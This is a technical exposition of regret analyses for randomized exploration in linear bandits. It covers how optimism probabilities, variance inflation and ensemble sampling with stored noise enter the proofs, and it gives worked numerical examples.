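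To bound the leftover, let $J(\theta)$ be the value of the best current arm if $\theta$ were the true parameter. The leftover is then $J(\theta^*)-J(\tilde\theta_t)$. Let $\theta^-$ be the vector with the lowest value of $J$ among those that condition 1 allows, and let $L=J(\theta^-)$. Since $J(\tilde\theta_t)\ge L$, the leftover is at most $J(\theta^*)-L$. Both $L$ and this bound are fixed given the history.

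The next step is Markov's inequality. It states that a random quantity $Y$ that is never negative reaches a level $c>0$ with probability at most $E[Y]/c$. Take $Y=J(\tilde\theta_t)-L$ and $c=J(\theta^*)-L$ (and count $Y$ as zero if condition 1 fails). In an optimistic round $Y$ is at least $c$, and this happens with probability at least $p$. So $p\le E[Y]/c$, or

$$J(\theta^*)-L\le\frac1p\,E\big[J(\tilde\theta_t)-L\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}\big].$$

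The argument converts a bound on the probability of optimism into a bound on the loss. Subtracting $L$ matters because Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity, and estimated rewards can be negative.

The right-hand side is small if the algorithm plays arms with little uncertainty. The played arm $x_t$ has value $J(\tilde\theta_t)$ under $\tilde\theta_t$ and at most $L$ under $\theta^-$. Both vectors are within $\gamma$ of the true parameter, so the arm's values under them differ by at most $2\gamma w_t$. The leftover is therefore at most $(2\gamma/p)\,E[w_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]$.

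Suppose $J(\theta^*)=0.6$, $L=0.2$ and $p=0.159$. The leftover could be as large as 0.4, but then $J(\tilde\theta_t)-L$ must average at least 0.064, and the expected uncertainty of the played arm must be at least $0.032/\gamma$. So when the possible loss is large, the algorithm is also likely to play an uncertain arm and learn from it.

Abeille and Lazaric explain the $1/p$ factor in another way. The loss in an optimistic round is small, and the round also limits the loss in later rounds because it tests an arm that matters for the value of the best choice. If each round is optimistic with probability $p$, the next optimistic round comes after $1/p$ rounds on average, or about 6.3 when $p=0.159$.

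It remains to add up the rounds. The determinant argument from the linear model bounds the sum of the uncertainties of the arms played:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\le\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big)}.$$

But the bound on the leftover contains the uncertainty averaged over the noise the algorithm might have drawn, while the determinant argument applies only to the arms it actually played. The algorithm could in principle, by chance, keep playing arms with less uncertainty than this average, and it would then learn less than the proof assumes.

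The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits this bad luck. It applies to sums whose terms have mean zero given the past and lie in a bounded range. Here each term is the expected uncertainty minus the actual one. Uncertainties lie between 0 and $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(E[w_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]-w_t\big)\le\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\lambda}\log\frac1\delta}.$$

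With ten features, 10,000 rounds, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 152, while the bound on $\sum_tw_t$ is about 1,176, so the correction is fairly small. Multiplying the two sums by their factors and adding them gives the theorem.

### How much noise the best arm needs

To use the theorem, we need to find $p$. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest estimated value under $\tilde\theta_t$, so that value is at least $x_t^{*\top}\tilde\theta_t$, the estimate for the truly best arm. The round is therefore optimistic whenever $\tilde\theta_t$ doesn't underestimate the best arm.

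The model is the ridge estimate plus noise. Write $n_t=\tilde\theta_t-\hat\theta_{t-1}$ for the noise. The model avoids underestimating the best arm exactly when

$$x_t^{*\top}n_t\ge x_t^{*\top}(\theta^*-\hat\theta_{t-1}).$$

The right-hand side is how much the ridge estimate underestimates this arm's reward. If the confidence ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, this shortfall is at most $\beta_{t-1}\lVert x_t^*\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. The round is therefore optimistic if the noise in the best arm's estimate is at least the confidence radius times that arm's uncertainty, which is Lee and Oh's sufficient condition.

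With the initial perturbation $w$ included, this noise is exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$ times the arm's uncertainty. The reason is that it is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, the entries of $w$ and the noise $z_s$ on each reward, and the variance of this sum is

$$\sigma_R^2\;x_t^{*\top}V_{t-1}^{-1}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_sx_s^\top\Big)V_{t-1}^{-1}x_t^*=\sigma_R^2\,\lVert x_t^*\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}^2.$$

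The matrix in brackets is $V_{t-1}$, so it cancels one of the two inverses. The confidence bound is also a multiple of the arm's uncertainty, so the uncertainty cancels when comparing the two.

For $\sigma_R=\beta_T$, the probability of optimism is at least

$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\beta_{t-1}}{\beta_T}\Big)\ge1-\Phi(1)\approx0.159,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most $z$. The calculation needs fresh noise at one point. The history fixes the arms played, and with them all the weights, but it reveals nothing about the noise the algorithm is about to draw. With stored noise this is no longer true, because the same noise has already influenced the choice of arms.

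The figure 0.159 is for the worst case, in which the ridge estimate for the best arm is too low by as much as the confidence interval allows. The probability of optimism is at least one half if that estimate is exactly right, and larger if the estimate is too high. The confidence radius also starts out smaller than $\beta_T$. In the click example with ten features and 10,000 rounds, it rises from 2.5 to 5.4, so the guaranteed probability falls from about 0.32 in the first round to 0.159 in the last.

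Condition 2 requires the round to be optimistic and the estimate to stay within $\gamma$. Lee and Oh choose $\gamma$ so that the noise is too large with probability at most $\delta/T$, so both requirements hold with probability at least $0.159-\delta/T$. They then halve $p$ to about 0.079 to cover the subtracted $\delta/T$. This simplifies the formula but nearly doubles the bound, even though $\delta/T$ is only one in a million for $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds.

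### An example with one feature

Suppose each arm has a single feature, the best arm's feature is 1, and the algorithm has pulled only this arm, four times. With $\lambda=1$, the matrix $V$ is the number $1+4=5$, and the arm's uncertainty is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$. The ridge estimate is the sum of the four rewards divided by 5, and its error is at most $\beta/\sqrt5$.

The algorithm adds noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each reward and draws $w$ with the same standard deviation. The noise in the estimate is

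$$\frac{w+z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4}{5}.$$

The numerator has variance $5\beta^2$, so the noise has standard deviation $\sqrt5\,\beta/5=\beta/\sqrt5$, which equals the width of the confidence bound. If the estimate is too low by this full width, an upward shift of at least one standard deviation makes up for it, which happens with probability 0.159.

If the algorithm perturbs the rewards but leaves out $w$, the numerator has variance $4\beta^2$. The standard deviation of the noise falls to $0.4\beta$, but the possible error is still $0.447\beta$, so the noise must rise by 1.12 standard deviations to offset it. This has probability 0.13. After one pull, the noise would have to rise by 1.41 standard deviations, which has probability 0.08. With $w$, the probability is at least 0.159 in both cases.

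### Why an upper tail bound is not enough

Most probability inequalities in machine learning are upper bounds on the tails of a distribution, which show that large deviations are rare. The confidence radius depends on a bound of this kind. Such a bound cannot prove optimism, because noise that is always zero also satisfies it, and adding zero noise gives the greedy algorithm.

A lower bound on the variance also needs to be paired with an upper tail bound. Without the tail bound, the noise could be zero in nearly every round and enormous once in a million rounds, so it would have a large variance but almost never raise the best arm's estimate.

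Lee and Oh use this combination to extend the proof beyond Gaussian noise. They take independent noise values that are symmetric around zero, have variance at least $1/2$ and have tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's. Let $Y$ be any weighted sum of these values in which the squared weights add up to 1. The average of $Y^2$ is then at least 0.5, and one can ask which values of $Y$ contribute to it:

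- Values between $-1/3$ and $1/3$ contribute at most $1/9$.
- Values beyond 4 in either direction contribute at most 0.0121, by the upper tail bound.
- The remaining values must supply at least 0.377. Since $Y^2$ is at most 16 there, $Y$ must lie more than $1/3$ from zero with probability at least 0.0235.

By symmetry, at least half of this probability is on the positive side, so $Y$ exceeds $1/3$ with probability at least 0.01. The result covers uniform noise and the fair coin flips of Kveton and colleagues, after centring and rescaling. The threshold of $1/3$ means the noise must be three times as large as before to exceed the confidence radius, and the probability of 0.01 raises $2/p$ from about 13 to 200. The bound is loose for sums of many small coin flips, where the true probability is close to the Gaussian one, because the proof has to cover every distribution in the class and every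 set of weights.

Abeille and Lazaric state the two requirements on the noise as a definition. They write the noise as $\beta_tV_t^{-1/2}\eta$ for a random vector $\eta$ and require that

$$P(u^\top\eta\ge1)\ge p\quad\text{for every direction }u\text{ of length 1},$$

together with an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d\log(d/\delta)}$ on the length of $\eta$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$. A standard Gaussian vector qualifies, as does a vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\sqrt d$ (for $d\ge2$). A vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 does not, because it reaches 1 in a given direction with probability zero. This corresponds to sampling a parameter uniformly from the confidence ellipsoid. It looks like a natural way to explore, yet it may have no chance at all of being optimistic.

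### The price of noise in every direction

The confidence radius grows like $\sqrt d$, so the noise on each reward must too. Researchers use the term "variance inflation" for this increase over the Bayesian value $\sigma$.

Inflation enters the regret bound through $\gamma$. As in linear Thompson sampling, noise of size $\beta_T$ in every direction has total length about $\beta_T\sqrt d$, and $\gamma$ must be at least that large. Ignoring logarithms, $\beta_T\sqrt d$ is of order $d$ and the sum of the uncertainties is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, so their product is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

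For perturbed-history exploration with Gaussian noise, the exact bound of Lee and Oh is of order $(d\log T)^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and holds for any number of arms, even infinitely many. In the click example, the bound is about 3.7 million lost clicks over 10,000 rounds, compared with 12,750 for the upper confidence bound algorithm. It does not drop below one lost click per round until about 20 billion rounds.

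Some of this excess is easy to remove. The original $\gamma$ comes from an inequality that also covers stored noise. For fresh noise, using the length of a Gaussian vector directly reduces $\gamma$ from about 106 to 51. Keeping $p$ at 0.159 instead of halving it reduces the bound by nearly another factor of two. The theorem establishes the growth rate, but even with both changes the bound is about 0.9 million, which is still far too large to be informative at this horizon.

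With a finite number of arms $K$, the proof only needs to bound the errors for those arms, not for every feature vector. The noise in each arm's estimate is Gaussian with standard deviation $\beta_T$ times the arm's uncertainty. The largest of $K$ such values is typically only about $\sqrt{2\log K}$ standard deviations. Agrawal and Goyal use the smaller of two limits, $\sqrt{4d\log t}$ and $\sqrt{4\log(tK)}$. With ten features, 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, these are 19.2 and 7.2. The second limit replaces a factor of $\sqrt d$ with $\sqrt{\log K}$ and gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, up to logarithms in $T$.

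If the noise is not inflated, the regret bound still grows like $\sqrt T$, but its constant becomes very large. The noise has total length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, comparable to the confidence radius, but that length is spread over $d$ directions. In the one direction that matters, the noise is typically only about $\sigma$, while the proof works only if it reaches about $\sigma\sqrt d$. With $d=20$, that means rising by $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ standard deviations, so the lower bound on $p$ falls to about 4 in a million and the factor $2/p$ grows to around 500,000. This calculation leaves out the logarithm in the confidence radius. Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta=0.01$, including it raises the threshold to more than 11 standard deviations, which makes the lower bound on $p$ smaller still.

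These tiny probabilities assume that the best arm's estimate is as bad as the confidence bound permits, but in most histories it isn't nearly that bad. If the algorithm had collected its data without regard to the rewards, the estimate for one fixed arm would typically be off by about $\sigma$ times the arm's uncertainty, and uninflated noise would correct an error of that size quite often. The bound includes the factor $\sqrt d$ because it has to hold for all feature vectors at once and for data shaped by the algorithm's own choices.

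Abeille and Lazaric suspect that inflation by $\sqrt d$ may be too strong a requirement. Their proof needs the algorithm to play, often enough, an arm with at least as much uncertainty as the best arm. Optimistic parameters lead to such arms, but so do many others, even some that underestimate every arm. They also point out that for bandits with independent arms, the probability of optimism rises as data accumulate, so a small initial probability might do less harm than the proof assumes. They leave open whether this carries over to linear models. It cannot hold for all of them, since uninflated sampling has linear regret on some problems.

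### Older forms of the proof

The argument goes back to Agrawal and Goyal, who used it for linear Thompson sampling with Gaussian draws. They let the feature vectors change every round, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing all past arms and rewards. The steps above also work in that setting, because they deal with one round at a time and the algorithm draws its noise after the feature vectors are known.

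These proofs divide the arms into two groups instead of comparing the model with the most pessimistic vector $\theta^-$. An arm is saturated if the reward lost by playing it exceeds a constant $g_t$ times its uncertainty. The algorithm has tested such an arm enough to identify it as inferior. All other arms are unsaturated, including the best arm, because playing it loses no reward.

The constant $g_t$ is large enough that, with high probability, no saturated arm's sampled value exceeds the best arm's true mean. If the best arm's sampled value exceeds that mean, it beats every saturated arm, so the algorithm plays an unsaturated one. The algorithm therefore plays an unsaturated arm with probability at least $p-1/t^2$, where $1/t^2$ allows for unusually large noise.

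Let $\bar a$ be the unsaturated arm with the least uncertainty, $\bar s$. When the algorithm plays an unsaturated arm, that arm's uncertainty is at least $\bar s$, so the expected uncertainty of the played arm is at least $(p-1/t^2)\,\bar s$. The loss in any round is at most $2g_t\bar s$ plus $g_t$ times the played arm's uncertainty, because playing $\bar a$ would lose at most $g_t\bar s$ and the played arm had a higher sampled value than $\bar a$. Together, these bounds show that the expected loss is at most about $3g_t/p$ times the expected uncertainty of the played arm. This has the same form as the bound from Markov's inequality, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality again completes the proof.

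Abeille and Lazaric use a geometric argument instead of the two groups of arms. The function $J$ is convex, and wherever it has a gradient, the gradient is the feature vector of the best arm under $\theta$. The loss in a non-optimistic round is therefore at most the uncertainty of an arm that some optimistic parameter would select, multiplied by the distance between that parameter and the sampled one.

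They also prove optimism differently. They find the point of the confidence ellipsoid where $J$ is highest and draw the plane that touches the ellipsoid there. By convexity, $J$ is at least as high at every parameter on the far side of the plane, so a sample that lands there is optimistic. Because this point depends on the set of arms and the history, they require large enough noise in every direction. Lee and Oh need it only in the direction of the best arm. This weaker requirement makes no difference for fresh Gaussian noise, which has the same spread in all directions after dividing by the uncertainty. It does help with stored noise, where the proof has to account for the dependence between the noise and the arms.

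The papers also use different values of $p$, although all of them rely on the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation. Agrawal and Goyal use $1/(4e\sqrt\pi)\approx0.052$, as do Jia and colleagues for their neural algorithm NPR. Abeille and Lazaric use $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})\approx0.086$. The exact probability is about 0.159, so using the smallest constant instead makes the leading term of a regret bound about three times larger.

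The smaller values come from a general inequality for Gaussian tails. The upper bound in Agrawal and Goyal's printed version is slightly wrong. It limits the probability of a deviation beyond two standard deviations to 0.038, but the true probability is 0.046. The proof of optimism uses the lower bound, which is correct.

### Taking the highest of several draws

Acting on the highest prediction makes an ensemble more optimistic, and this also works when several fresh sets of noise are drawn in the same round. If each of $M$ models overestimates the best arm with probability at least $p$, independently of the others given the history, the probability that none does is at most $(1-p)^M$. With $p=0.159$ and 18 models, this probability is at most 4.5%, so each round has a more than 95% chance of having at least one optimistic model.

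*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024), which applies this idea to games with unknown payoffs, shows that the largest of $M$ independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at least $w$ with probability $1-\Phi(w/\sigma)^M$. The largest draw also overshoots more as $M$ grows, but the increase is slow. The paper uses an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\log(M\sqrt t)}$ standard deviations, which after 10,000 rounds is 3.0 for one draw and 3.9 for 18.

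The arm with the highest prediction across all models also ranks highest under the model that made that prediction, so the theorem of Lee and Oh still applies. With 18 draws, the factor $1+2/p$ falls from 13.6 to 3.1. In the click example, $\gamma$ rises only from 51 to 54, so the leading term shrinks by a factor of about four. The algorithm must fit 18 models per round to achieve this, and the growth rate $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ stays the same.

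Extra draws can compensate for smaller noise, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. The following values come directly from the Gaussian distribution and apply when the best arm's estimate is as low as the confidence bound permits.

| Noise scale | Probability of optimism with one draw | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $2\beta$ | 0.31 | 9 |
| $\beta$ | 0.159 | 18 |
| $\beta/2$ | 0.023 | 131 |
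| $\beta/3$ | 0.0013 | 2,218 |
| $\beta/\sqrt{20}$ | 0.000004 | about 770,000 |

The last row corresponds to uninflated noise with 20 features. Repeated draws therefore do not remove the need for variance inflation, at least in the worst case that the proof has to cover.

*Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses the maximum in reinforcement learning, where an action also affects which situation the algorithm faces next. The algorithm plays episodes of $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step and estimates each action's value by regression on the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. For each step, it draws $M$ sets of noise, fits $M$ regressions and keeps the highest estimate for each action. In the linear case it perturbs both the regression targets and the regulariser,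 so the noise is exactly Gaussian, as in the bandit.

A high probability of optimism is particularly useful here because each step's estimate is used to compute the estimates for earlier steps, so underestimating a valuable situation at a late step also lowers the earlier estimates. If ten steps were each independently optimistic with probability 0.159, all ten would be optimistic about once in 100 million attempts. With enough draws, Ishfaq and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimates are optimistic at every step of every episode at once. The resulting regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, where $T$ counts steps. This matches the bound for a comparable upper confidence bound algorithm and improves on an earlier bound for randomised exploration by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

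The theorem uses $M=d\log(\delta/9)/\log\Phi(1)$ draws, which is about 394 for ten features and $\delta=0.01$. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. The experiments used a neural network with eight draws on MountainCar, where a car gets no reward until it reaches the top of a hill. On DeepSea, a grid where the agent must keep moving right despite a small penalty to reach the one large reward, performance improved as $M$ grew with the noise fixed at a low level. The experiments also used a tuned noise size, because the theoretical value often made learning slow.

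## Proving optimism when each ensemble member keeps its noise

With fresh noise, the history carries no information about the noise an algorithm is about to use. An ensemble with stored noise has already drawn it. The history fixes all $m$ perturbed estimates, and the only thing left to chance in round $t$ is which member the algorithm picks. Call a member optimistic if acting on it would make the round optimistic. Then

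$$P(\text{optimism}\mid\mathcal H_{t-1})=\frac{\text{number of optimistic members}}{m}.$$

The general regret theorem from the previous section requires this fraction to stay above a constant $p$ in every round, except for a few unlikely histories. Lee and Oh allowed these exceptions because of stored noise.

The arms played also depend on the noise, so they give information about it. Suppose the ensemble of ten from the two-arm example has not returned to the better arm for 100 rounds. If even one member rated that arm highest, the algorithm would have had to fail to sample that member 100 times in a row, which has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. So it is almost certain that no member has enough noise to prefer the better arm, although each had a 21% chance of it at the outset. The noise is therefore not Gaussian given the arms played, although the calculation for fresh noise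 treated it as Gaussian.

Upper bounds on the noise still hold. The algorithm chooses an arm before it draws the noise for that pull, so each noise value is independent of everything earlier. For each member, the sum $\sum_s x_sz_s^j$ is therefore a martingale, and the inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved for reward noise bounds its size however the algorithm chose the arms. Optimism requires a lower bound, which is harder to prove.

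### Fixing the arms first

Lee and Oh first consider a sequence of arms fixed in advance. The noise cannot influence these arms, so the calculation for fresh noise applies to each ensemble member. If the noise has standard deviation $\beta_T$, then with probability at least $q=1-\Phi(1)\approx0.159$, the noise in the best arm's estimate is at least the confidence radius times the arm's uncertainty. The member's noise must also not be too large overall. Both conditions hold with probability at least $q-\delta/T$, which Lee and Oh round down to $q/2$, as with fresh noise.

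Each member thus passes the test with probability at least $q/2$, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of $m$ independent values between 0 and 1 falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its expectation with probability at most $\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=q/4$, this gives

$$P\big(\text{fraction of members that pass}<q/4\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{q^2m}{8}\Big).$$

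The ordinary Hoeffding inequality is enough here because the members are independent once the arms are fixed, though Lee and Oh cite the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a version for dependent data. For 1,000 members the bound is 4.3%, and for 10,000 it is about 2 in 100 trillion.

The algorithm chooses its sequence of arms as it runs, and its choices depend on the noise. But if the fraction is high enough along every possible sequence, it is high enough along the one the algorithm takes. By a union bound, the probability that some sequence fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. With $K$ arms there are $K^T$ sequences, so $m$ would have to exceed $(8/q^2)\,T\log K$, which is about 12 million members for 50 arms and 10,000 rounds. Such a result would be worthless, because $T$ members, each used for one round, already provide fresh noise every round.

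### Counting pulls instead of sequences

Most of these sequences differ only in the order of the pulls, but the matrix $V$ and each arm's uncertainty depend only on how many times the algorithm has pulled each arm. Each count lies between 0 and $T-1$, so there are at most $T^K$ combinations of counts. Lee and Oh credit the idea to Lu and Van Roy.

This takes some care, because the order of pulls matters if each noise value belongs to a round. Suppose the algorithm pulls arms A and B once each. If it pulls A first, A's reward gets the noise from round 1 and B's gets the noise from round 2. If it pulls B first, the two values are swapped. An ensemble member could be optimistic under one order but not the other, so the union bound would have to treat the two orders separately.

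In an appendix, Lee and Oh solve this by attaching the noise to arms instead of rounds. Before the first round, each member receives a list of $T$ noise values for every arm. When the algorithm pulls an arm for the $n$th time, the member uses the $n$th value on that arm's list. All the values are independent, have the same distribution, and play no part in any decision before their turn. The rewritten algorithm therefore behaves exactly like the original, with the same probability for every course of events. (Nobody needs to run it this way, since the lists exist only for the proof.)

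With lists, a member's noise after any number of rounds depends only on the lists and the pull counts, so A before B and B before A become the same case. For each combination of counts, Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. The total failure probability is at most $T^K\exp(-q^2m/8)$, which is below $\delta$ if

$$m\ge\frac{8}{q^2}\Big(K\log T+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The required ensemble size now grows with the logarithm of the horizon. The regret theorem applies with $p=q/4\approx0.04$ and gives a bound of order $(d\log T)^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same order as for fresh noise. This $p$ is half the value Lee and Oh use for fresh noise, because the fraction of passing members can fall below its expectation. In the click example with ten features, halving $p$ roughly doubles the regret bound, from 3.7 to 7.2 million lost clicks over 10,000 rounds.

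Neither $K$ nor $m$ appears in the regret bound itself. A larger $m$ makes it more likely that at least one member has extreme noise, but only the member that acts in a given round can add to that round's regret, and the algorithm picks that member without regard to its noise. The proof therefore needs one upper bound per round instead of one per member and round.

### Why the arms must stay the same

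The counting argument requires a fixed, finite set of arms. If the feature vectors change every round, as they do with a stream of news readers, there are $TK$ different vectors and the algorithm pulls each at most once, so no two orderings coincide. There are again $K^T$ cases, and the required ensemble size grows in proportion to $T$. The theorem therefore does not cover the contextual problem that Li and colleagues studied at Yahoo, although the algorithm runs there unchanged.

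The same argument would still work in principle if the number of contexts were limited. With 100 types of visitor and 50 articles, it would use 5,000 feature vectors instead of 50, plus a small allowance because the best article differs between types. Over 10,000 rounds, it would require about 15 million ensemble members.

Infinite arm sets cause a similar problem. One can replace the unit ball with a finite grid of arms, but Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, estimate that a grid with small error needs on the order of $2^{d-1}$ arms, which is more than 500,000 for $d = 20$ features.

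### How many members the counting argument requires

For 50 arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the factor $8/q^2$ is about 318 and the bracket is about 464, so the condition requires about 147,000 members, almost 15 times the number of rounds. The required number of members falls below the number of rounds only after about 195,000 rounds. Sun and colleagues ran the linear algorithm on a problem of this size with 25 members.

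Much of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same deviation bound for a value that is 1 with probability 0.08 as for a fair coin flip. The multiplicative Chernoff bound is tighter when the probability is small. Under it, a sum of independent 0/1 values with expectation $\mu$ is at most $\mu/2$ with probability at most $\exp(-\mu/8)$. Here $\mu$ is at least $qm/2$, so the bound on the failure probability for each combination of counts becomes $\exp(-qm/16)$, and the constant in the condition falls from $8/q^2\approx318$ to $16/q\approx101$.

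Switching from Hoeffding's inequality to Chernoff's matters more for other kinds of noise. For symmetric noise with light tails, such as coin flips, Lee and Oh guarantee a passing probability of only 0.01, so the switch reduces the constant from 80,000 to 1,600.

A second reduction comes from keeping $q-\delta/T$ instead of rounding it down to $q/2$, since $\delta/T$ is only 5 in a million here. One can also use the exact exponential rate for binomial tails and count only the combinations whose pulls add up to fewer than $T$. The figures below apply these changes one after another, with the guaranteed fraction kept at $q/4$.

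| Calculation | Members required |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, as published | 147,000 |
| Chernoff's bound instead | 47,000 |
| Passing probability kept at 0.159 | 10,400 |
| Exact rate for binomial tails | 6,400 |
| Exact number of combinations of counts | 4,400 |

The last figure is smaller than the number of rounds, but still more than a hundred times what Sun and colleagues used. Most of the remaining gap comes from the union bound, which covers every combination of counts, including those an algorithm would almost never produce, such as 9,000 pulls of the worst arm.

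### One optimistic member in every direction

The other approach avoids listing histories by showing that the members' noise is spread out in every direction of feature space in every round. The argument then holds whichever arms the algorithm played and whichever arm is best.

In 2024, Janz and colleagues used this idea to prove the first valid frequentist bound for an ensemble much smaller than the number of rounds $T$. The 2017 analysis by Lu and Van Roy contained an error, and a later Bayesian bound by Qin and colleagues required an ensemble that grows at least in proportion to $T$. Janz and colleagues change the algorithm slightly so that, in each round, it picks a member and flips a coin to decide whether to add that member's noise to the ridge estimate or subtract it. The $m$ members thus provide $2m$ candidate models.

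Write $S_t^j$ for member $j$'s accumulated noise before scaling, that is, its initial random vector plus $\sum_sx_sz_s^j$. The central quantity is the average squared noise in a direction $u$:

$$R_t(u)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{(u^\top S_t^j)^2}{u^\top V_tu}.$$

If $u=V_t^{-1}x$ for some arm $x$, $R_t(u)$ is the members' average squared noise in the estimate for $x$, divided by the arm's squared uncertainty. The proof shows that with enough members, $R_t(u)$ stays between $1/49$ and $100/49$ for all directions and rounds at once.

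The lower limit holds because the average corrects itself. When the algorithm plays an arm that points partly along $u$, every member receives new noise in that direction, and the expected change in $R_t(u)$ is

$$\big(v-R_t(u)\big)\,Q_t,$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single noise value and $Q_t\ge0$ is larger the more the arm points along $u$. If the average has fallen below $v$, playing in this direction tends to raise it again. If the algorithm avoids the direction, the average stays where it is. So no pattern of choices can steadily wear it down. (The noise in this paper is uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the printed proof sets $v$ to $2/3$. The variance is in fact $1/3$, so the constants need adjusting, but the growth rates do not.)

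If the squared noise averages at least $1/49$ across the members, at least one member has noise of size $1/7$ or more. The algorithm multiplies the noise by seven times the confidence radius, so that member makes up for the largest possible underestimate if the coin flip gives its noise the right sign. The coin flip is there because the squares don't determine the signs.

This ensures that at least one of the $2m$ candidates is optimistic, so the proof can guarantee only that the probability of optimism is at least $1/(2m)$. The regret bound is proportional to the inverse of that probability and to the largest noise any member might have, which the proof limits to order $\sqrt m$ in the same units. Together these contribute a factor of order $m^{3/2}$. With $m$ of order $d\log T$, the regret bound is of order $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$, a factor of about $d$ worse than for Thompson sampling.

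The bound also gets worse as the ensemble grows, and doubling $m$ multiplies it by 2.8. Lee and Oh call this counter-intuitive, since larger ensembles do well in practice. Janz and colleagues agree that the analysis is probably loose, and they attribute this to one step. They need the largest squared noise among the members to be big enough, and they prove this by showing that the average is big enough. If they could show that a fixed share of the members, say half, had large noise, the probability of optimism would no longer shrink with $m$.

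They also note that the problem disappears if the algorithm uses the highest prediction among all candidates. It then needs only one optimistic candidate, and the regret bound improves to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

### A fixed share of optimistic members

Two years later, Janz and colleagues, with Akhavan in place of Litvak, found a way to control the share of members directly. Their algorithm uses Gaussian noise and no coin flip. It multiplies the noise by 40 times the confidence radius, so a member is optimistic if its unscaled noise in the best arm's estimate is at least $1/40$ of the arm's uncertainty. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least a tenth of the members meet this condition in every round and every direction, provided that

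$$m\ge2000\,d\log\frac T\delta.$$

This gives $p=1/10$ for any ensemble size. The regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for any closed set of arms in the unit ball, finite or infinite.

The proof starts with a single fixed direction $u$. In round $s$ the algorithm plays arm $x_s$, and each member's noise in this direction changes by $u^\top x_s$ times a new, independent standard Gaussian value. The arm may depend on all earlier noise but not on the new values, so the algorithm controls only the factor $u^\top x_s$, which is the same for all members.

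Steps like these come from Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time interval of length $a$ is Gaussian with variance $a$. The $m$ ensemble members correspond to $m$ independent Brownian paths that share a clock. Round $s$ advances the clock by $(u^\top x_s)^2$, and the paths' positions at that time are the members' noise. The algorithm's choice of arms determines how far the clock advances but does not affect the paths. If at least a tenth of the paths are high enough at every possible clock time, then at least a tenth are high enough at whatever times the algorithm's choices produce, even though those choices depend on past observations.

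The shared clock is essential because if each member had its own, the algorithm could stop every path at a low point, and the fraction of high paths could be much smaller. The members of a linear ensemble share a clock because they all train on the same arms.

The clock runs from $\lambda$ to at most $\lambda+T$. The proof divides this range into intervals using checkpoints, each $e^{1/250}$ times the one before. With $\lambda=80$ and 10,000 rounds, there are 1,210 intervals. At each checkpoint, the ratio of a path to the square root of the clock time is a standard Gaussian variable, so it exceeds 0.25 with probability 0.4. If it does, it stays above $1/20$ until the next checkpoint with probability at least one half, because the checkpoints are so close together. Each path's ratio therefore stays above $1/20$ throughout a given interval with probability at least 0.2. By Chernoff's bound,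 the probability that this happens for fewer than a tenth of the $m$ paths is at most $\exp(-m/40)$.

For one direction, a union bound over the intervals requires about 400 ensemble members when $\delta=0.05$, regardless of the number of features. This requirement hardly grows with the horizon $T$, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals, which itself grows like $\log T$.

But one direction is not enough, because the relevant direction, $V_{t-1}^{-1}x^*$, where $x^*$ is the best arm, depends on $V$ and so on the algorithm's choices. Lee and Oh can list all the directions that might occur, because there is one for each combination of pull counts. Janz and colleagues cover the whole sphere with a net of closely spaced directions and show that the noise changes little between neighbours. They require $1/20$ at the points of the net so that at least $1/40$ remains between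 them.

The net must be very fine to offset the magnification caused by dividing by the uncertainty. After $T$ rounds, $V$ can be about $T/\lambda$ times larger in one direction than in another, so the division can magnify a small difference in direction by a factor of order $\sqrt{T/\lambda}$. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, the net has about $56{,}000^{20}$ points. The logarithm of that number, about 219, accounts for most of the required ensemble size.

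For this example, the published condition requires about 488,000 members, more than three times as many as the counting argument requires with 50 arms. Most of that number comes from rounding to get a simple formula. About 9,200 members satisfy the more detailed condition in the proof.

The constants in the regret bound are also larger. Lee and Oh multiply the leading term by about 51, while Janz and colleagues multiply a comparable term by 1,600. The noise is large too. The theorem requires $\lambda\ge80$, so the confidence radius is at least 8.9 if $\theta^*$ may have length 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of more than 350, even when the rewards are clicks, recorded as 0 or 1.

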